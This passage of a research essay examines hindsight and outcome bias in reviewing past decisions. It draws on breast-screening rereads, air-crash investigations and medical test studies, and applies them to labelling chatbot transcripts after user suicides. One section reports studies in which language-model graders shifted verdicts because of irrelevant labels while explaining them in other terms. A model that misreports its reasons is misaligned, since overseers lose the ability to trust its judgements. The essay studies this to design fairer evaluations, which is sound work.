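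In an experiment on judging auditors, however, fairly mild instructions to the evaluators appeared to counteract outcome bias. Instructions may work better when they give people something specific to do. Arkes, Faust, Guilmette and Hart (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Those who had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might be correct showed hindsight bias less often than those who did not. Aiyer and colleagues cite a similar finding, that outcome bias weakened when people first considered what the decision-maker had intended.

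A developer could adapt this with little extra work by having labellers write down the most plausible harmless explanation for a message before labelling it a warning. For the message about the car, the explanation might be that she had sold it. The labeller could still decide that the message was a warning, but would have to consider the harmless explanation first.

Hiding the outcome is the most reliable remedy, because it puts the labeller in the same position as the uninformed groups in these experiments. Deleting the last line of a transcript is not enough if the labeller knows that every transcript came from an incident, so the set must also include harmless conversations. Radiologists do something similar when they reread old scans from cancer patients mixed with scans from healthy people. For decisions still to be made, reviewers can write down their estimates before anyone knows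 the result, which also prevents the memory errors found in the Nixon study.

### When an outcome is real evidence

Ignoring outcomes altogether would be a mistake. We don't usually set up inquiries into policies that worked, and Baron and Hershey agree that a bad result can be good evidence of a bad decision if the decision-maker knew something the evaluator doesn't. Suppose a company's reviewers are careless in half the cases where they dismiss a flag, and violence follows three in 10,000 careless dismissals and one in 10,000 careful ones. An outsider who knows only that violence followed a particular dismissal should raise the probability that it was careless from 50% to 75%.

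An outsider who can read everything the reviewer read, along with the reviewer's reasons, can judge the dismissal directly and learns little more from the outcome. This is clearest for an automated detector, because a complete log of its inputs contains everything it had to work with. The user's later death doesn't show whether the detector classified an ambiguous message sensibly. Companies that keep their files closed have weaker grounds to complain of hindsight, because they leave outsiders little but the outcome to judge by.

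People can also learn from an outcome how often such things happen. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who knows of four wars just like the one being judged, two of them won by the Gurkhas. After hearing of another Gurkha victory, the judge can reasonably raise its probability from 50% to 60% (three wins in five), a shift about as large as the average one in Fischhoff's experiment. But his students had no such record to update, and the later groups had to say what they or others would have thought without knowing the outcome, so learning from it gave them no reason to change that answer.

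How much to learn from one case depends on how many similar cases there are. Yudkowsky's example is the *Challenger* space shuttle, which exploded in 1986 after a seal stiffened in the cold. Engineers had seen signs of trouble with the seals, but preventing the disaster without hindsight would have meant acting on every warning that looked equally serious. The loss should be compared with the burden of acting on all those warnings, and for a detector much of that burden is false positives.

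### Language models as graders

Many of the tests described earlier use a language model to label or grade conversations, and the model can read a note about how a case ended just as a person can. Researchers have begun to adapt the experiments on people for language models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg et al., 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight. For hindsight, it checked whether a model's estimates moved towards the true answer once the model had seen it. In people, the size of the effect differs between general-knowledge questions, real events and case histories, so a model's score on one kind of question may be a poor guide to how it would label a transcript.

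Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, followed Fischhoff's design more closely. Jhang used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and put them to recent models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model first estimates the probability of an outcome without knowing what happened (F). In a separate call, it reads that the outcome occurred, is asked to set this aside, and estimates the probability from the situation alone (I). Averaging over the two outcomes gives the shift:

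shift = ½ × [(I₁ − F₁) + (I₂ − F₂)]

A model that could fully ignore the outcome would score about zero. Another condition omits the instruction to ignore the outcome, and comparing the two shows how much the instruction helps. The situations come from a public dataset, so models may have memorized some of them during training.

Jhang preregistered 45 tests covering hindsight and four other biases. Eleven came out in the predicted direction, and only one exceeded the smallest effect Jhang had decided in advance would matter. That result came from the hindsight experiment but concerned a different error, in which gpt-oss-120b was less than certain that an outcome had occurred, even though it had just read that it had. The study mainly tested whether asking a model for several estimates reduces its biases, so the count doesn't show that models are free of hindsight bias. Jhang also cites a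 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues that is more relevant to labelling transcripts. When models compared clinical timelines, their judgements shifted with the outcome in a way consistent with hindsight bias.

A grader's explanation may not reveal such a shift. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of answers to which the researchers had attached irrelevant labels, such as whether a person or a machine had written them. Swapping the labels moved the verdicts by up to 16 percentage points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini. Both models explained their verdicts in terms of clarity and completeness and never mentioned the labels. These models are now old, and the study varied labels rather than outcomes. Still, a developer who wants to know whether a grader is using the ending should test it with different endings. The grader could receive each transcript three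 times, with a note that the user died, a note that the user recovered, and no note. The developer would then compare which message the grader marks as the first warning in each version.

Removing the note may not be enough for well-known cases. A model asked to reason as if it were September 2008 can draw on what it learned in training about the financial crisis that followed. *HindsightBench* (2026) offers a way to measure this and applies it to 15 models from seven companies. The same problem could arise with Adam Raine's chats, since a model trained on the news coverage may associate a quoted message with his death. Changing the names and dates would help only partly, because the most widely quoted lines are often the ones a labeller is supposed to judge. Transcripts that have never been public would be better for a blinded test.

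## Rereading old mammograms after a cancer is found

Breast-screening programmes that reread old mammograms after a cancer is found face much the same problem as a developer reviewing a transcript after a death. They have a record that looked harmless at the time, know what happened next, and want to know whether someone should have noticed a problem. Radiologists have measured how much the answer depends on what the reviewer knows.

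The cases are interval cancers, which are found between two screening rounds, after a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that led to no cancer diagnosis. Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 for screening every two years and has about 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.2 cancers found at screening, according to Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*. European guidelines and the Norwegian programme's manual recommend regular reviews of earlier images, which can help with quality control and training (*Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*).

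McCann (1999), in *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm*, describes four conclusions a reviewer can reach. Some tumours grew after the screening, and some don't show on a mammogram even at diagnosis. Others left "minimal signs" on the earlier image, too vague to justify further tests. The rest are false negatives, which radiologists missed or misread. Reviewers have to judge whether a faint mark was a minimal sign or a miss, and knowing the outcome can easily affect that judgement.

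### How the method of review changes the answer

The largest comparison, from Norway, is Hofvind and colleagues' *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005). Six radiologists reviewed images from 231 women with interval cancers, 117 women whose cancers screening had caught, and 373 healthy women. Working alone, they classed 46 of the interval cancers (19.9%) as missed when they were blinded and all the images were mixed together, and 83 (35.9%) when they were informed about the cancers. Reading in pairs or reaching a consensus made little difference.

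The scoring rule affected the count even more. Thirty-nine cancers counted as missed when at least four radiologists had to score the image 2 ("probably benign") or higher on a five-point scale. Raising the required score to 4 ("probably malignant") left three (1.3%). A programme could therefore report missing three of these cancers or 83, depending on the design of the review.

In *Interval breast cancers in screening*, Ciatto, Catarzi and colleagues (2007) had six radiologists review images from 20 interval cancers mixed with 80 images from women without cancer. The radiologists reviewed the set three times, with more information each time. On average, they classed 24% of the interval cancers as screening errors when blinded, 33% when partly informed and 42% when fully informed. Some of the rise may have come from looking at the same images again.

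The radiologists also classed 19% of the 80 healthy women's images as screening errors and another 18% as showing minimal signs. That is 37% of the healthy women, compared with 30% of the women with interval cancers in the blinded round. With only 20 cancers, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is little sign that the blinded readers could tell the two groups apart. Without the healthy women for comparison, the 24% would have looked like proof that radiologists had overlooked a quarter of the cancers.

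Knowing that a cancer followed can affect what a reader finds on an old mammogram, even if the reader doesn't know where the cancer was. In the Stockholm study that McCann summarises, the reviewers never saw the later images that showed the tumour. Three reviewers found 12% to 15% of 59 interval cancers when these were mixed with 416 other images, but 25% to 27% when they read only interval cancers. In the mixed set, they also wrongly recalled 3% to 11% of the normal cases.

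Even blinded reviewers usually know that they are taking part in a review. Nearly half the women in Hofvind and colleagues' set had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening, and a reader who expects cancers will look harder. Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, removed that expectation by changing the labels on 21 old cases and adding them to radiologists' daily work, at most one a day. The radiologists classed three (14%) as missed. In an earlier review of the same cases, readers who knew it was a review had classed six (29%) as missed. A difference of three cancers proves little, and one application of the work, according to the abstract, is to support radiologists facing lawsuits.

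A Dutch study found no such gap. In *A blind review and an informed review of interval breast cancer cases*, radiologists from two units reread 92 cases as part of their daily workload. Both readings caught 15% of the cancers, and one reading but not the other caught a further 21%. The average reading therefore caught about 26%, close to the 25% that the informed review classed as screening errors. But recall rates in the programme rose during the study, so the radiologists may have been more suspicious than usual.

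| Study | Interval cancers | Slipped into daily work | Mixed set, known review | Told that cancer followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofvind and colleagues | 231 | – | 20–23% | 34–36% |
| Ciatto and colleagues | 20 | – | 24% | 42% |
| Stockholm | 59 | – | 12–15% | 25–27% |
| Gordon and colleagues | 21 | 14% | 29% | – |
| Limburg, the Netherlands | 92 | 26% per reading | – | 25% |

In the first three studies, telling individual readers about the cancer raised the share classed as missed by 75% to 90%, compared with individual readings done without that knowledge. This distortion is larger than the modest average effect in psychology experiments might suggest, probably because so many of these images are close to the threshold.

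### Lung tumours on earlier X-rays

The Mayo Lung Project, an American study in the 1970s, screened male smokers with a chest X-ray every four months. According to *Impossible errors* (Maskell, 2018), a later analysis of 50 tumours in the outer parts of the lung found that 45 (90%) were visible on at least one earlier film. None of those films had led to a diagnosis at the time.

Maskell, a former president of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, thinks perhaps most of these were not real mistakes. He describes a radiologist who finds a tumour in a woman's colon and then looks at a scan taken a couple of years earlier to check for kidney stones. Knowing exactly where to look, the radiologist sees what could be a polyp. The mark is there, but in Maskell's view no radiologist could have called it a polyp at the time.

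The number of films also helps explain the 90%. Suppose a reader who knows the position of a tumour has a 10% chance of seeing a meaningless smudge there on any one film. With six earlier films, the chance of seeing a smudge on at least one is 47%. To measure this effect, researchers could pick spots on the films of men who stayed healthy, tell readers that tumours later grew there, and count how often the readers saw something.

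A smaller Japanese study tried to separate plain misses from signs visible only in hindsight. *Technical Report No. 17-86* (1989) describes 17 lung cancers that doctors did not diagnose when the tumors first appeared on an X-ray. Eleven were equivocal and detectable only by going back over the series of films. A reader might fairly have been expected to catch the other six.

Knowing the answer may change what a radiologist sees. Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, asked 34 radiologists to tell two kinds of abnormality apart on mammograms with varying amounts of visual noise. On the noisiest images, they scored 0.60 if they had already seen the clear version and 0.55 if they had not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The effect was small, but a reviewer who honestly reports seeing a cancer plainly may still misjudge what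 the first reader could see.

### The same distinction in a long conversation

A sign is visible in retrospect if someone who knows where to look can find it. It is detectable in practice if a reader working through ordinary cases would flag it without also flagging too many harmless signs.

Suppose a user sends a chatbot 3,000 messages over two months, and in one of them asks whether a neighbour could keep her cat for good. She later dies by suicide. A reviewer who searches the log for farewells will find the message about the cat within minutes. But if one in 5,000 harmless messages looks at least as worrying, about 45% of harmless conversations of that length will contain one. So a detector that flagged every conversation with such a message would be close to useless, even though the message is visible in retrospect.

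The comparison with X-rays is limited because a tumour can be too faint to see, while every message in a log is legible. A reviewer who misses a problem in a log must therefore have been inattentive or misinterpreted the text, and a language model that reads everything should be less prone to inattention.

Radiologists also have a biopsy to confirm where the cancer was, so they can check whether a reader marked the right spot. In the Stockholm study, one unit recalled almost as many women with interval cancers for the wrong area or the wrong breast as for the right area. Nothing similar can confirm which message in a conversation was the warning, or whether there was one. A detector might flag the woman's conversation because of a joke about her landlord, and an evaluator who looked only at the outcome would count the flag as a success.

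### Why radiologists still use informed review

Hofvind and colleagues recommend using both kinds of review, because readers learn from seeing what they overlooked. Informed review can find subtle signs that nobody would otherwise think to look for, and these can then be used in training or in a new detector. It is misleading only when someone uses it to estimate how many cases a competent reader would have caught.

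Reviewers can combine blinded reading with reading that uses the later images. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, five radiologists first read 110 earlier examinations blinded. The 53 that all five found normal counted as true negatives and weren't discussed further. The radiologists then discussed the other 57 with the later images in front of them. A team reviewing transcripts could likewise discuss only the cases that at least one blinded reader had marked.

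Studying missed cancers may also make radiologists too suspicious. In the Dutch programme, both recalls and false positives in daily practice rose significantly during the review and stayed higher afterwards. The review may not have caused this, but one would expect it from radiologists who had just been shown cancers they had missed. A developer who tunes a detector on incidents also risks more false positives.

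Studying false alarms could help balance this. Martiniussen and colleagues reviewed 120 mammograms that two AI systems had both rated among the riskiest 5%, from women who developed no cancer in the following six years. Calcium deposits alone triggered about 70% of these alarms but accounted for only 25% of a comparison group of cancers. When the radiologists could compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, they rated 93% as normal. Without the earlier ones, they rated 58% as normal, even though they knew none of the women had cancer. A user's earlier chats might help in the same way, for example by showing that they have always made grim jokes.

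### AI readers on the same old images

Companies now sell AI systems that read mammograms, and interval cancers are an obvious test for them. Only some recent studies also report false alarms on healthy women at the threshold used to detect the cancers.

Bahl, Langarica and colleagues (2025), in *AI to Reduce the Interval Cancer Rate of Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, ran one system on the earlier images of 224 women with interval cancers, and it marked the right spot in 32.6%. They concluded that AI could reduce interval cancers by nearly a third. At the same threshold, the system also flagged 14.1% of 333 healthy women whom radiologists had also judged healthy. At Norway's rate, 18 in 10,000 women would go on to have an interval cancer. The system would correctly mark about six of these tumours and flag roughly 1,400 healthy women. Interval cancers would therefore fall by a third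 at this threshold only if radiologists picked out all six, so a third is the maximum reduction.

Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, tested another system on 119 Swiss interval cancers. It gave 25.2% of them a score of at least 50. According to the system's manufacturer, 13.4% of women without breast cancer score that high. Three radiologists had seen nothing worth investigating in 82 of the 119, and the system gave 13.4% of these a score of at least 50. Subelack and colleagues take this as a sign that AI can add to what radiologists see. But the rate is the same as for women without breast cancer, so these high scores could all be false alarms, unrelated to the cancers found later.

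Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, studied only interval cancers, 46 in total. The AI marked the right place in 35% and the wrong place in 24%. They estimate that AI could help find about 20% of interval cancers earlier, but they say they did not investigate false positives in screening, so the estimate does not show how many false positives would accompany those earlier detections.

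Studies of whole screening populations give clearer evidence. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system flagged 25.0% of interval cancers among 115,973 British mammograms, with a false-positive rate of 5.7%, compared with 4.8% for the first human reader. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports that, in Norway, the 10% of examinations the system scored as riskiest contained 38% of the interval cancers, and the top 1% contained 8.1%. These systems detect a real signal in the earlier images, but most interval cancers fall outside the flagged group.

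An AI's measured sensitivity can fall a great deal when it must also mark the cancer in the right place. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, which covered women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, the AI gave 10 of 18 interval cancers an intermediate or elevated risk score but marked the actual tumour in only three. Counting all 10 as detections would put its sensitivity at 56% instead of 17%.

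The estimated benefit also depends on the AI's threshold. In a 2021 Swedish study of 429 interval cancers, the AI correctly located 83 tumours that reviewers could see in retrospect and gave them its highest risk score, suggesting a possible 19.3% reduction in interval cancers. The estimate fell to 11.2% with the threshold set to recall 4% of women, and to 4.7% with it set to recall 1% (*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*).

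A randomised trial in Sweden has since tested AI-supported reading in about 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The 12% reduction was not statistically significant, so the trial is compatible with a modest benefit or none. Unlike the reviewers of old images, the radiologists in the trial had to decide which of the AI's warnings to believe before anyone knew who had cancer.

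## Aircraft accidents compared with flights that ended safely

Breast-screening reviewers can mix scans from healthy women with scans from women who had cancer, but air-crash investigators start with a single flight. The wreckage, radar track and cockpit recording show in detail what that crew did, but not how many other crews did the same thing that month and landed safely. Researchers have tried to find out by tracking ordinary flights on radar and putting observers in cockpits.

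Researchers have plenty of safe flights to study. Airlines make nearly 40 million flights a year and had 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, according to IATA (2026), their trade association. A safe landing therefore follows almost everything pilots do, including their mistakes.

### The crew's decisions on flight 1420

On the night of 1 June 1999, American Airlines flight 1420 approached Little Rock, Arkansas, with 145 people on board as a thunderstorm neared the airport. The jet landed on a wet runway, ran off the end and hit the supports of a lighting system. The captain and ten passengers died.

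The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aircraft accidents in the United States, named two probable causes in *Runway Overrun During Landing, American Airlines Flight 1420* (2001). The crew did not abandon the approach when severe thunderstorms had moved into the area, and they did not make sure that the spoilers, wing panels that help an aircraft brake, had come up after touchdown. Both pilots had been awake for at least 16 hours, and their fatigue contributed to the accident, as did the stress of trying to land ahead of the weather.

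The cockpit recording sounds damning to anyone who knows how the flight ended. About 25 minutes before landing, the captain said they had to "get over there quick". With three and a half minutes left, he said they were "goin' right into this", and about a minute before touchdown he called the approach "a can of worms".

The NTSB did not treat the whole approach as a mistake. It found that during the descent the crew could reasonably have believed they would land before the storm arrived, and that they might still have believed it as the controller lined them up with the runway. But by the second warning of wind shear (a sudden change in wind over a short distance), two and a half minutes before touchdown, the crosswind was above American's limit for landing, and the NTSB concluded that the crew should have recognised that they could not continue. American had set that limit before the flight,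 which makes this finding hard to dismiss as hindsight. The captain had recalled the right figure for a wet runway, 20 knots. The first officer thought it was 25 and took out the manual, but the captain signalled him to put it away.

Landing in the storm would not by itself have caused the crash. The NTSB calculated that with the spoilers up and reverse thrust at the recommended level, the aircraft could have stopped about 700 feet before the end of the runway. Other American Airlines crews also missed spoiler failures. When investigators watched the airline's simulator training, the spoilers failed to come up in seven practice landings, and no trainee called it out. Eight months after the crash, another American Airlines crew landed at Palm Springs without noticing that the spoilers had not come up.

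### Storm encounters at Dallas

Two days after the crash, *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft* (Rhoda and Pawlak, 1999), a study from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, reported how often pilots fly into storms. It used weather radar and flight tracks from nine stormy days in 1997, so the crash could not have influenced the data. Over 63 hours, about 4,300 aircraft came in to land at the two main Dallas airports, and 1,279 of them encountered storm cells a total of 1,952 times. The table shows how often they flew through the cells instead of around them. "Heavy" means level 3 or above on the US weather service's six-level scale of rain intensity.

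| Type of encounter | Encounters | Flew through | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All storm cells | 1,952 | 1,310 | 67% |
| Heavy, more than 25 km from the airport | 611 | 157 | 26% |
| Heavy, within 25 km | 297 | 266 | 90% |
| Heavy, within 25 km, another aircraft on the route in the last ten minutes | 220 | 211 | 96% |
| Heavy, within 25 km, no aircraft ahead | 51 | 22 | 43% |

Air traffic controllers had a rule of thumb that pilots generally avoid storms of level 3 or higher. The rule was roughly true far from the airport but badly wrong close to it. In a follow-up paper, *Aircraft Encounters with Thunderstorms in Enroute vs. Terminal Airspace above Memphis, Tennessee*, Rhoda, Kocab and Pawlak (2002) called it a "surprising fact" that pilots often flew through storms near their destination airports. An investigator who relied on the rule would have concluded that flight 1420's crew did something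 few other pilots would do.

The NTSB concluded from the Dallas counts that flying into thunderstorms "occurs industry-wide". It noted that pilots were more likely to do so when they were close to the airport, flying after dark, running late or following another aircraft. Only the first three conditions applied to flight 1420.

The match is not as close as that suggests. Whether another aircraft had gone ahead made a large difference near the airport, and the Little Rock controller was handling no other aircraft in the air. The fairest comparison is therefore the last row of the table, 43% rather than 90%. That row covers only 51 encounters, so the true share could be anywhere from about 31% to 57%. Flight 1420 also may not have counted as late. It left more than two hours behind schedule, but Rhoda and Pawlak measured lateness by time in the air, and the flight took about 70 minutes against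 a scheduled 73.

The storm may also have been worse than most at Dallas. The NTSB describes it as having "extreme reflectivities", and the few Dallas pilots who met storms in the top category, also called extreme, all flew around them. But the controller lacked the colour weather display that would have shown this, and the aircraft's own radar pointed away from the storm for several minutes. If the comparison should be with crews who had the same information, what the pilots could see of the storm matters more than its true strength.

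The crew's choice to fly into heavy weather near the airport was not exceptional, even if the rate was 43%. The counts don't apply to the crosswind, because Rhoda and Pawlak did not study whether pilots landed in crosswinds above their airlines' limits. Someone could count how often crews do that after a wind-shear warning, and the rate might be far below 43%.

### What another crew would have done

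In *The Limits of Expertise*, a presentation of their 2007 book, Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2006) applied the same question to 19 American airline accidents from 1991 to 2000 that the NTSB had attributed mainly to crew error. For each accident, they asked why any airline crew, knowing only what this crew knew at the time, might have made the same error.

In an article for the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, Berman and Dismukes wrote that almost all experienced pilots in the same position would be vulnerable to similar decisions and errors. In at least nine of the 19 accidents, they saw signs of plan continuation bias, a tendency to stick to the original plan after conditions have changed. The pilots of flight 1420 were busy flying while evidence that the storm had arrived reached them piecemeal over about a quarter of an hour, through wind reports, visibility readings and glimpses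 through the windscreen. An investigator can review all of that evidence together in a few minutes.

This is expert judgement. The researchers knew that all 19 flights had ended in accidents, and they did not test other crews in the same situations in a simulator. "Vulnerable" is also imprecise, since it could describe a pilot who would make the error on one flight in a thousand or on every other flight. Dismukes and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on how typical the accident crews' actions were. Finding plan continuation bias in nine of the 19 accidents doesn't show that it is more common before accidents than before safe landings, where sticking to the plan usually works.

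In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, compares a crew to people inside a tunnel, who see only what is around them, while the investigator stands outside and can see where the tunnel leads. Saying that the pilots could have turned back does not explain why they continued. Investigators also pick out the cues that turned out to matter and leave out the many others that competed for the crew's attention. Dekker argues that people do what makes sense to them given their goals, knowledge and attention, so an investigator should find out why the action made sense.

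That is good advice for preventing the next accident, because the next crew will face the same pressures. It is less helpful for deciding whether a crew performed badly, since almost any action, even a careless one, made sense to the person who took it. An investigator judging a crew's performance needs either a standard set beforehand, such as the crosswind limit, or evidence of what other crews do in the same position.

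### Observers on ordinary flights

Airlines use Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA) to collect some of this evidence. A trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary scheduled flights and records threats, such as bad weather or a late change of runway, as well as the crew's errors and how they dealt with both. The airline promises not to use the notes to identify or punish anyone. Like a random sample of chatbot traffic, the flights are not chosen for how they ended.

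In 2006 Ashleigh Merritt and James Klinect of the University of Texas summarised about 4,500 such flights. On average, a flight had roughly four threats and three errors, and about 80% had at least one error. An error in the record of a crashed flight therefore explains very little on its own, because a careful observer would probably have found one even if the flight had landed safely.

Error counts are harder to compare. In a 1994 study, NTSB staff counted 302 crew errors in 37 major accidents, or about eight per accident, compared with three per flight in LOSA observations. But accident investigators can study recordings for months and know that something went wrong, while a LOSA observer has one chance to notice each error. A fairer test would give investigators recordings of safe flights too, without telling them which flights had crashed.

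The same 1994 study found that crews who had been awake longer made 40% more errors. It compared two groups of six crews, all of which had been in accidents, so the comparison can't show how much fatigue raises the chance of an accident.

LOSA observers may also see better flying than usual. The government official who oversaw American's fleet of this type of jet told the NTSB that he had never seen a major problem during inspection flights, but that crews were on "good behavior" when inspectors were present. LOSA's confidentiality should reduce this effect, but pilots still know someone is watching. The true error rates are therefore probably higher than the observed ones.

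### Unstable approaches

How crews handle unstable approaches on ordinary flights has drawn particular attention. Airlines require an aircraft to be at the right speed, on the right path and descending at a suitable rate by a set height, often 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. If it isn't, the approach is unstable and the crew should go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again.

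About 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews abandon the landing and go around in only about 3% of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). When accident investigators criticise a crew for continuing an unstable approach, they are therefore criticising what crews do in about 97% of unstable approaches.

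Smith, Jamieson and Curtis (2013) surveyed 2,340 pilots for *Why Do We Forgo the Go-Around?* to find out why pilots continue unstable approaches. They asked some pilots to recall an unstable approach they had continued and others one they had abandoned. If a pilot had experienced both, they chose at random which one to ask about. Pilots who had continued remembered seeing much less risk, and they were more often flying in clear weather. Fatigue was equally common in both groups, and so were challenges to the captain's authority. A researcher who had asked only about continued approaches might have blamed these two factors for the decision to continue.

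The survey relies on pilots' memories, and those who had followed the rule may have remembered being more alert than they were. It also compares two decisions, not safe landings with accidents, so fatigue could still make an accident more likely in other ways, such as by causing a crew to forget the spoilers.

### Common behaviour can still be dangerous

Continuing can be dangerous even if 97% of crews do it, though that figure may make it seem unfair to blame the few who crash. The danger can also be harder to notice because the practice is common. Berman and Dismukes point out that most deviations from procedure end in a successful landing, which teaches pilots that the deviation was safe. Over time they take greater chances without realising it.

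The aircraft that followed others into storms at Dallas may show the same thing. A pilot who has just watched another aircraft land has some reason to think it is safe to follow, but Rhoda and Pawlak warn that dangerous wind shear can develop in the few minutes between one aircraft and the next.

The Dallas counts also don't show that flying through storms is safe. Rhoda and Pawlak recorded flight paths, not accidents. Even if all 1,310 passages through storm cells ended safely, the rule of three means the true accident rate could still be as high as about one in 440, or roughly 1,700 times the rate for all flights in 2025.

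Based on these counts, the NTSB recommended that the government and the industry develop clear criteria for when to avoid a storm, instead of leaving each crew to judge. Knowing that a behaviour is common helps to decide whether the individual or the rules should change, but measuring how dangerous it is requires comparing accidents with safe flights.

### The relative-risk table

The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* found that 48% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of a runway, followed unstable approaches and 52% followed stable ones. As a rough example, the table applies those shares to an invented total of 100 excursions in 100 million approaches, 4% of which are unstable.

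| Approach | Excursion | No excursion | Total | Excursions per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 48 | 3,999,952 | 4,000,000 | 12 |
| Stable | 52 | 95,999,948 | 96,000,000 | 0.54 |

The relative risk is the rate in the first row divided by the rate in the second:

relative risk = (48 / 4,000,000) / (52 / 96,000,000) ≈ 22

An excursion is about 22 times as likely after an unstable approach as after a stable one. This ratio doesn't depend on the invented total, because doubling the number of excursions would double both rates.

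The accident file contains only the first column, 48 excursions after unstable approaches and 52 after stable ones. Without a count of safe flights, it can't show whether unstable approaches are riskier. If 48% of all approaches were unstable, the relative risk would be 1, and a reader who might conclude from the file that unstable approaches hardly matter would be right. If 70% were unstable, the relative risk would be 0.4, and unstable approaches would appear safer than stable ones.

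The relative risk of 22 is approximate, because the shares of excursions and of approaches come from different sets of data. If 10% of approaches were unstable, it would be about 8. The relative risk also depends on the kind of accident. According to Curtis, in *Go Around Decision Making*, stable approaches came before 66% of excursions off the side of a runway but 37% of those off the end. That gives relative risks of about 12 for the side and 41 for the end. The difference makes sense, because an aircraft that comes in too fast needs more runway to stop. In 2000, a Southwest Airlines jet landed at Burbank, California, more than 40 knots too fast, ran off the end of the runway and stopped near a service station.

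A relative risk doesn't prove that instability causes the excursions. Gusty wind can make an approach unstable and also push an aircraft sideways after it lands, in which case a steadier approach would have helped less than the relative risk implies. To separate the effect of instability from that of wind, researchers would have to compare stable and unstable approaches in similar weather.

Judging what would have prevented an accident reintroduces hindsight. A Flight Safety Foundation study found that going around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions, according to Aviation Week's *Checklist*. Only 48% followed unstable approaches, so at least 35% of all excursions followed a stable approach and were still judged preventable. In those cases the flight became unstable only during the landing, when the crew had seconds to react. Some crews could surely have gone around, but the need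 to do so is much easier to see afterwards.

Even with a relative risk of 22, an unstable approach is a poor predictor of an accident on any one flight, because 999,988 in a million unstable approaches end without an excursion. A go-around can still be worthwhile, since it usually takes only some extra time and fuel, but the Flight Safety Foundation notes that going around also has risks. In the table's 100 million approaches, making every crew follow the go-around rule would add about 3.9 million go-arounds and prevent at most 48 excursions, or one excursion for about every 80,000 extra go-arounds. Full compliance would therefore make flying safer only if fewer than about one in 80,000 of those go-arounds led to an equally serious accident.

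## Medical tests and alarms that did worse in practice than in their first studies

Air-safety researchers can't rerun an accident with another crew, but medical researchers have tried the same test on several groups of patients often enough to measure how much the choice of patients changes the result.

Researchers often first try a new test on people whose diagnosis is already clear. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a test can seem more accurate than it is unless the trial includes a broad range of people, both with and without the disease. They gave two examples of tests that seemed promising at first but later disappointed doctors. One measured carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein in the blood that doctors hoped would reveal bowel cancer. The other used a dye called nitro-blue tetrazolium to look for bacterial infection.

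Suppose a blood test catches 90% of advanced bowel cancers but 80% of early ones, and gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy volunteers but 20% of people with other bowel complaints. In a trial on advanced cases and healthy volunteers, the test will have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. If a family doctor uses it on patients with early cancers or other bowel complaints, its sensitivity will be 80% and its false-positive rate 20%. Researchers call this difference a spectrum effect.

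Spectrum effects add to the base-rate problem because they change sensitivity and the false-positive rate themselves. If one patient in 100 has cancer, the trial's rates imply a precision of 8.3%, but the family doctor gets 3.9%. A developer who tests a detector on notorious suicides and requests for recipes will still overestimate its precision after correcting for the base rate.

### How much clear cases inflate accuracy

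To compare studies of different tests, researchers use the diagnostic odds ratio. It is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease, divided by the odds of a positive result among people without it:

diagnostic odds ratio = [s / (1 − s)] / [f / (1 − f)]

As before, s is sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate. The ratio is 1 for a useless test. For the blood test, it is 81 in the trial (9 divided by 1/9) and 16 at the family doctor's (4 divided by 1/4), so the easy trial inflates the ratio about fivefold.

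Lijmer and colleagues measured the real inflation in 1999, using 184 studies with 218 evaluations of tests. Evaluations that compared known patients with a separate control group gave odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those that used an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Tripling the family doctor's odds ratio of 16 gives 48, which is the odds ratio of a test with a sensitivity of 87% and a false-positive rate of 13%. For a rare disease, that would make precision look about 1.7 times as high as it is.

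Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis on 487 other studies, using narrower categories of study design. The table shows the odds ratio in studies with each feature divided by the odds ratio in studies without it, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature of the study | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Known patients and a separate control group | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | – |
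| Severe cases and healthy controls | – | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) |
| Other comparisons of patients with controls | – | 1.1 (0.4–3.4) |
| Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test | – | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) |
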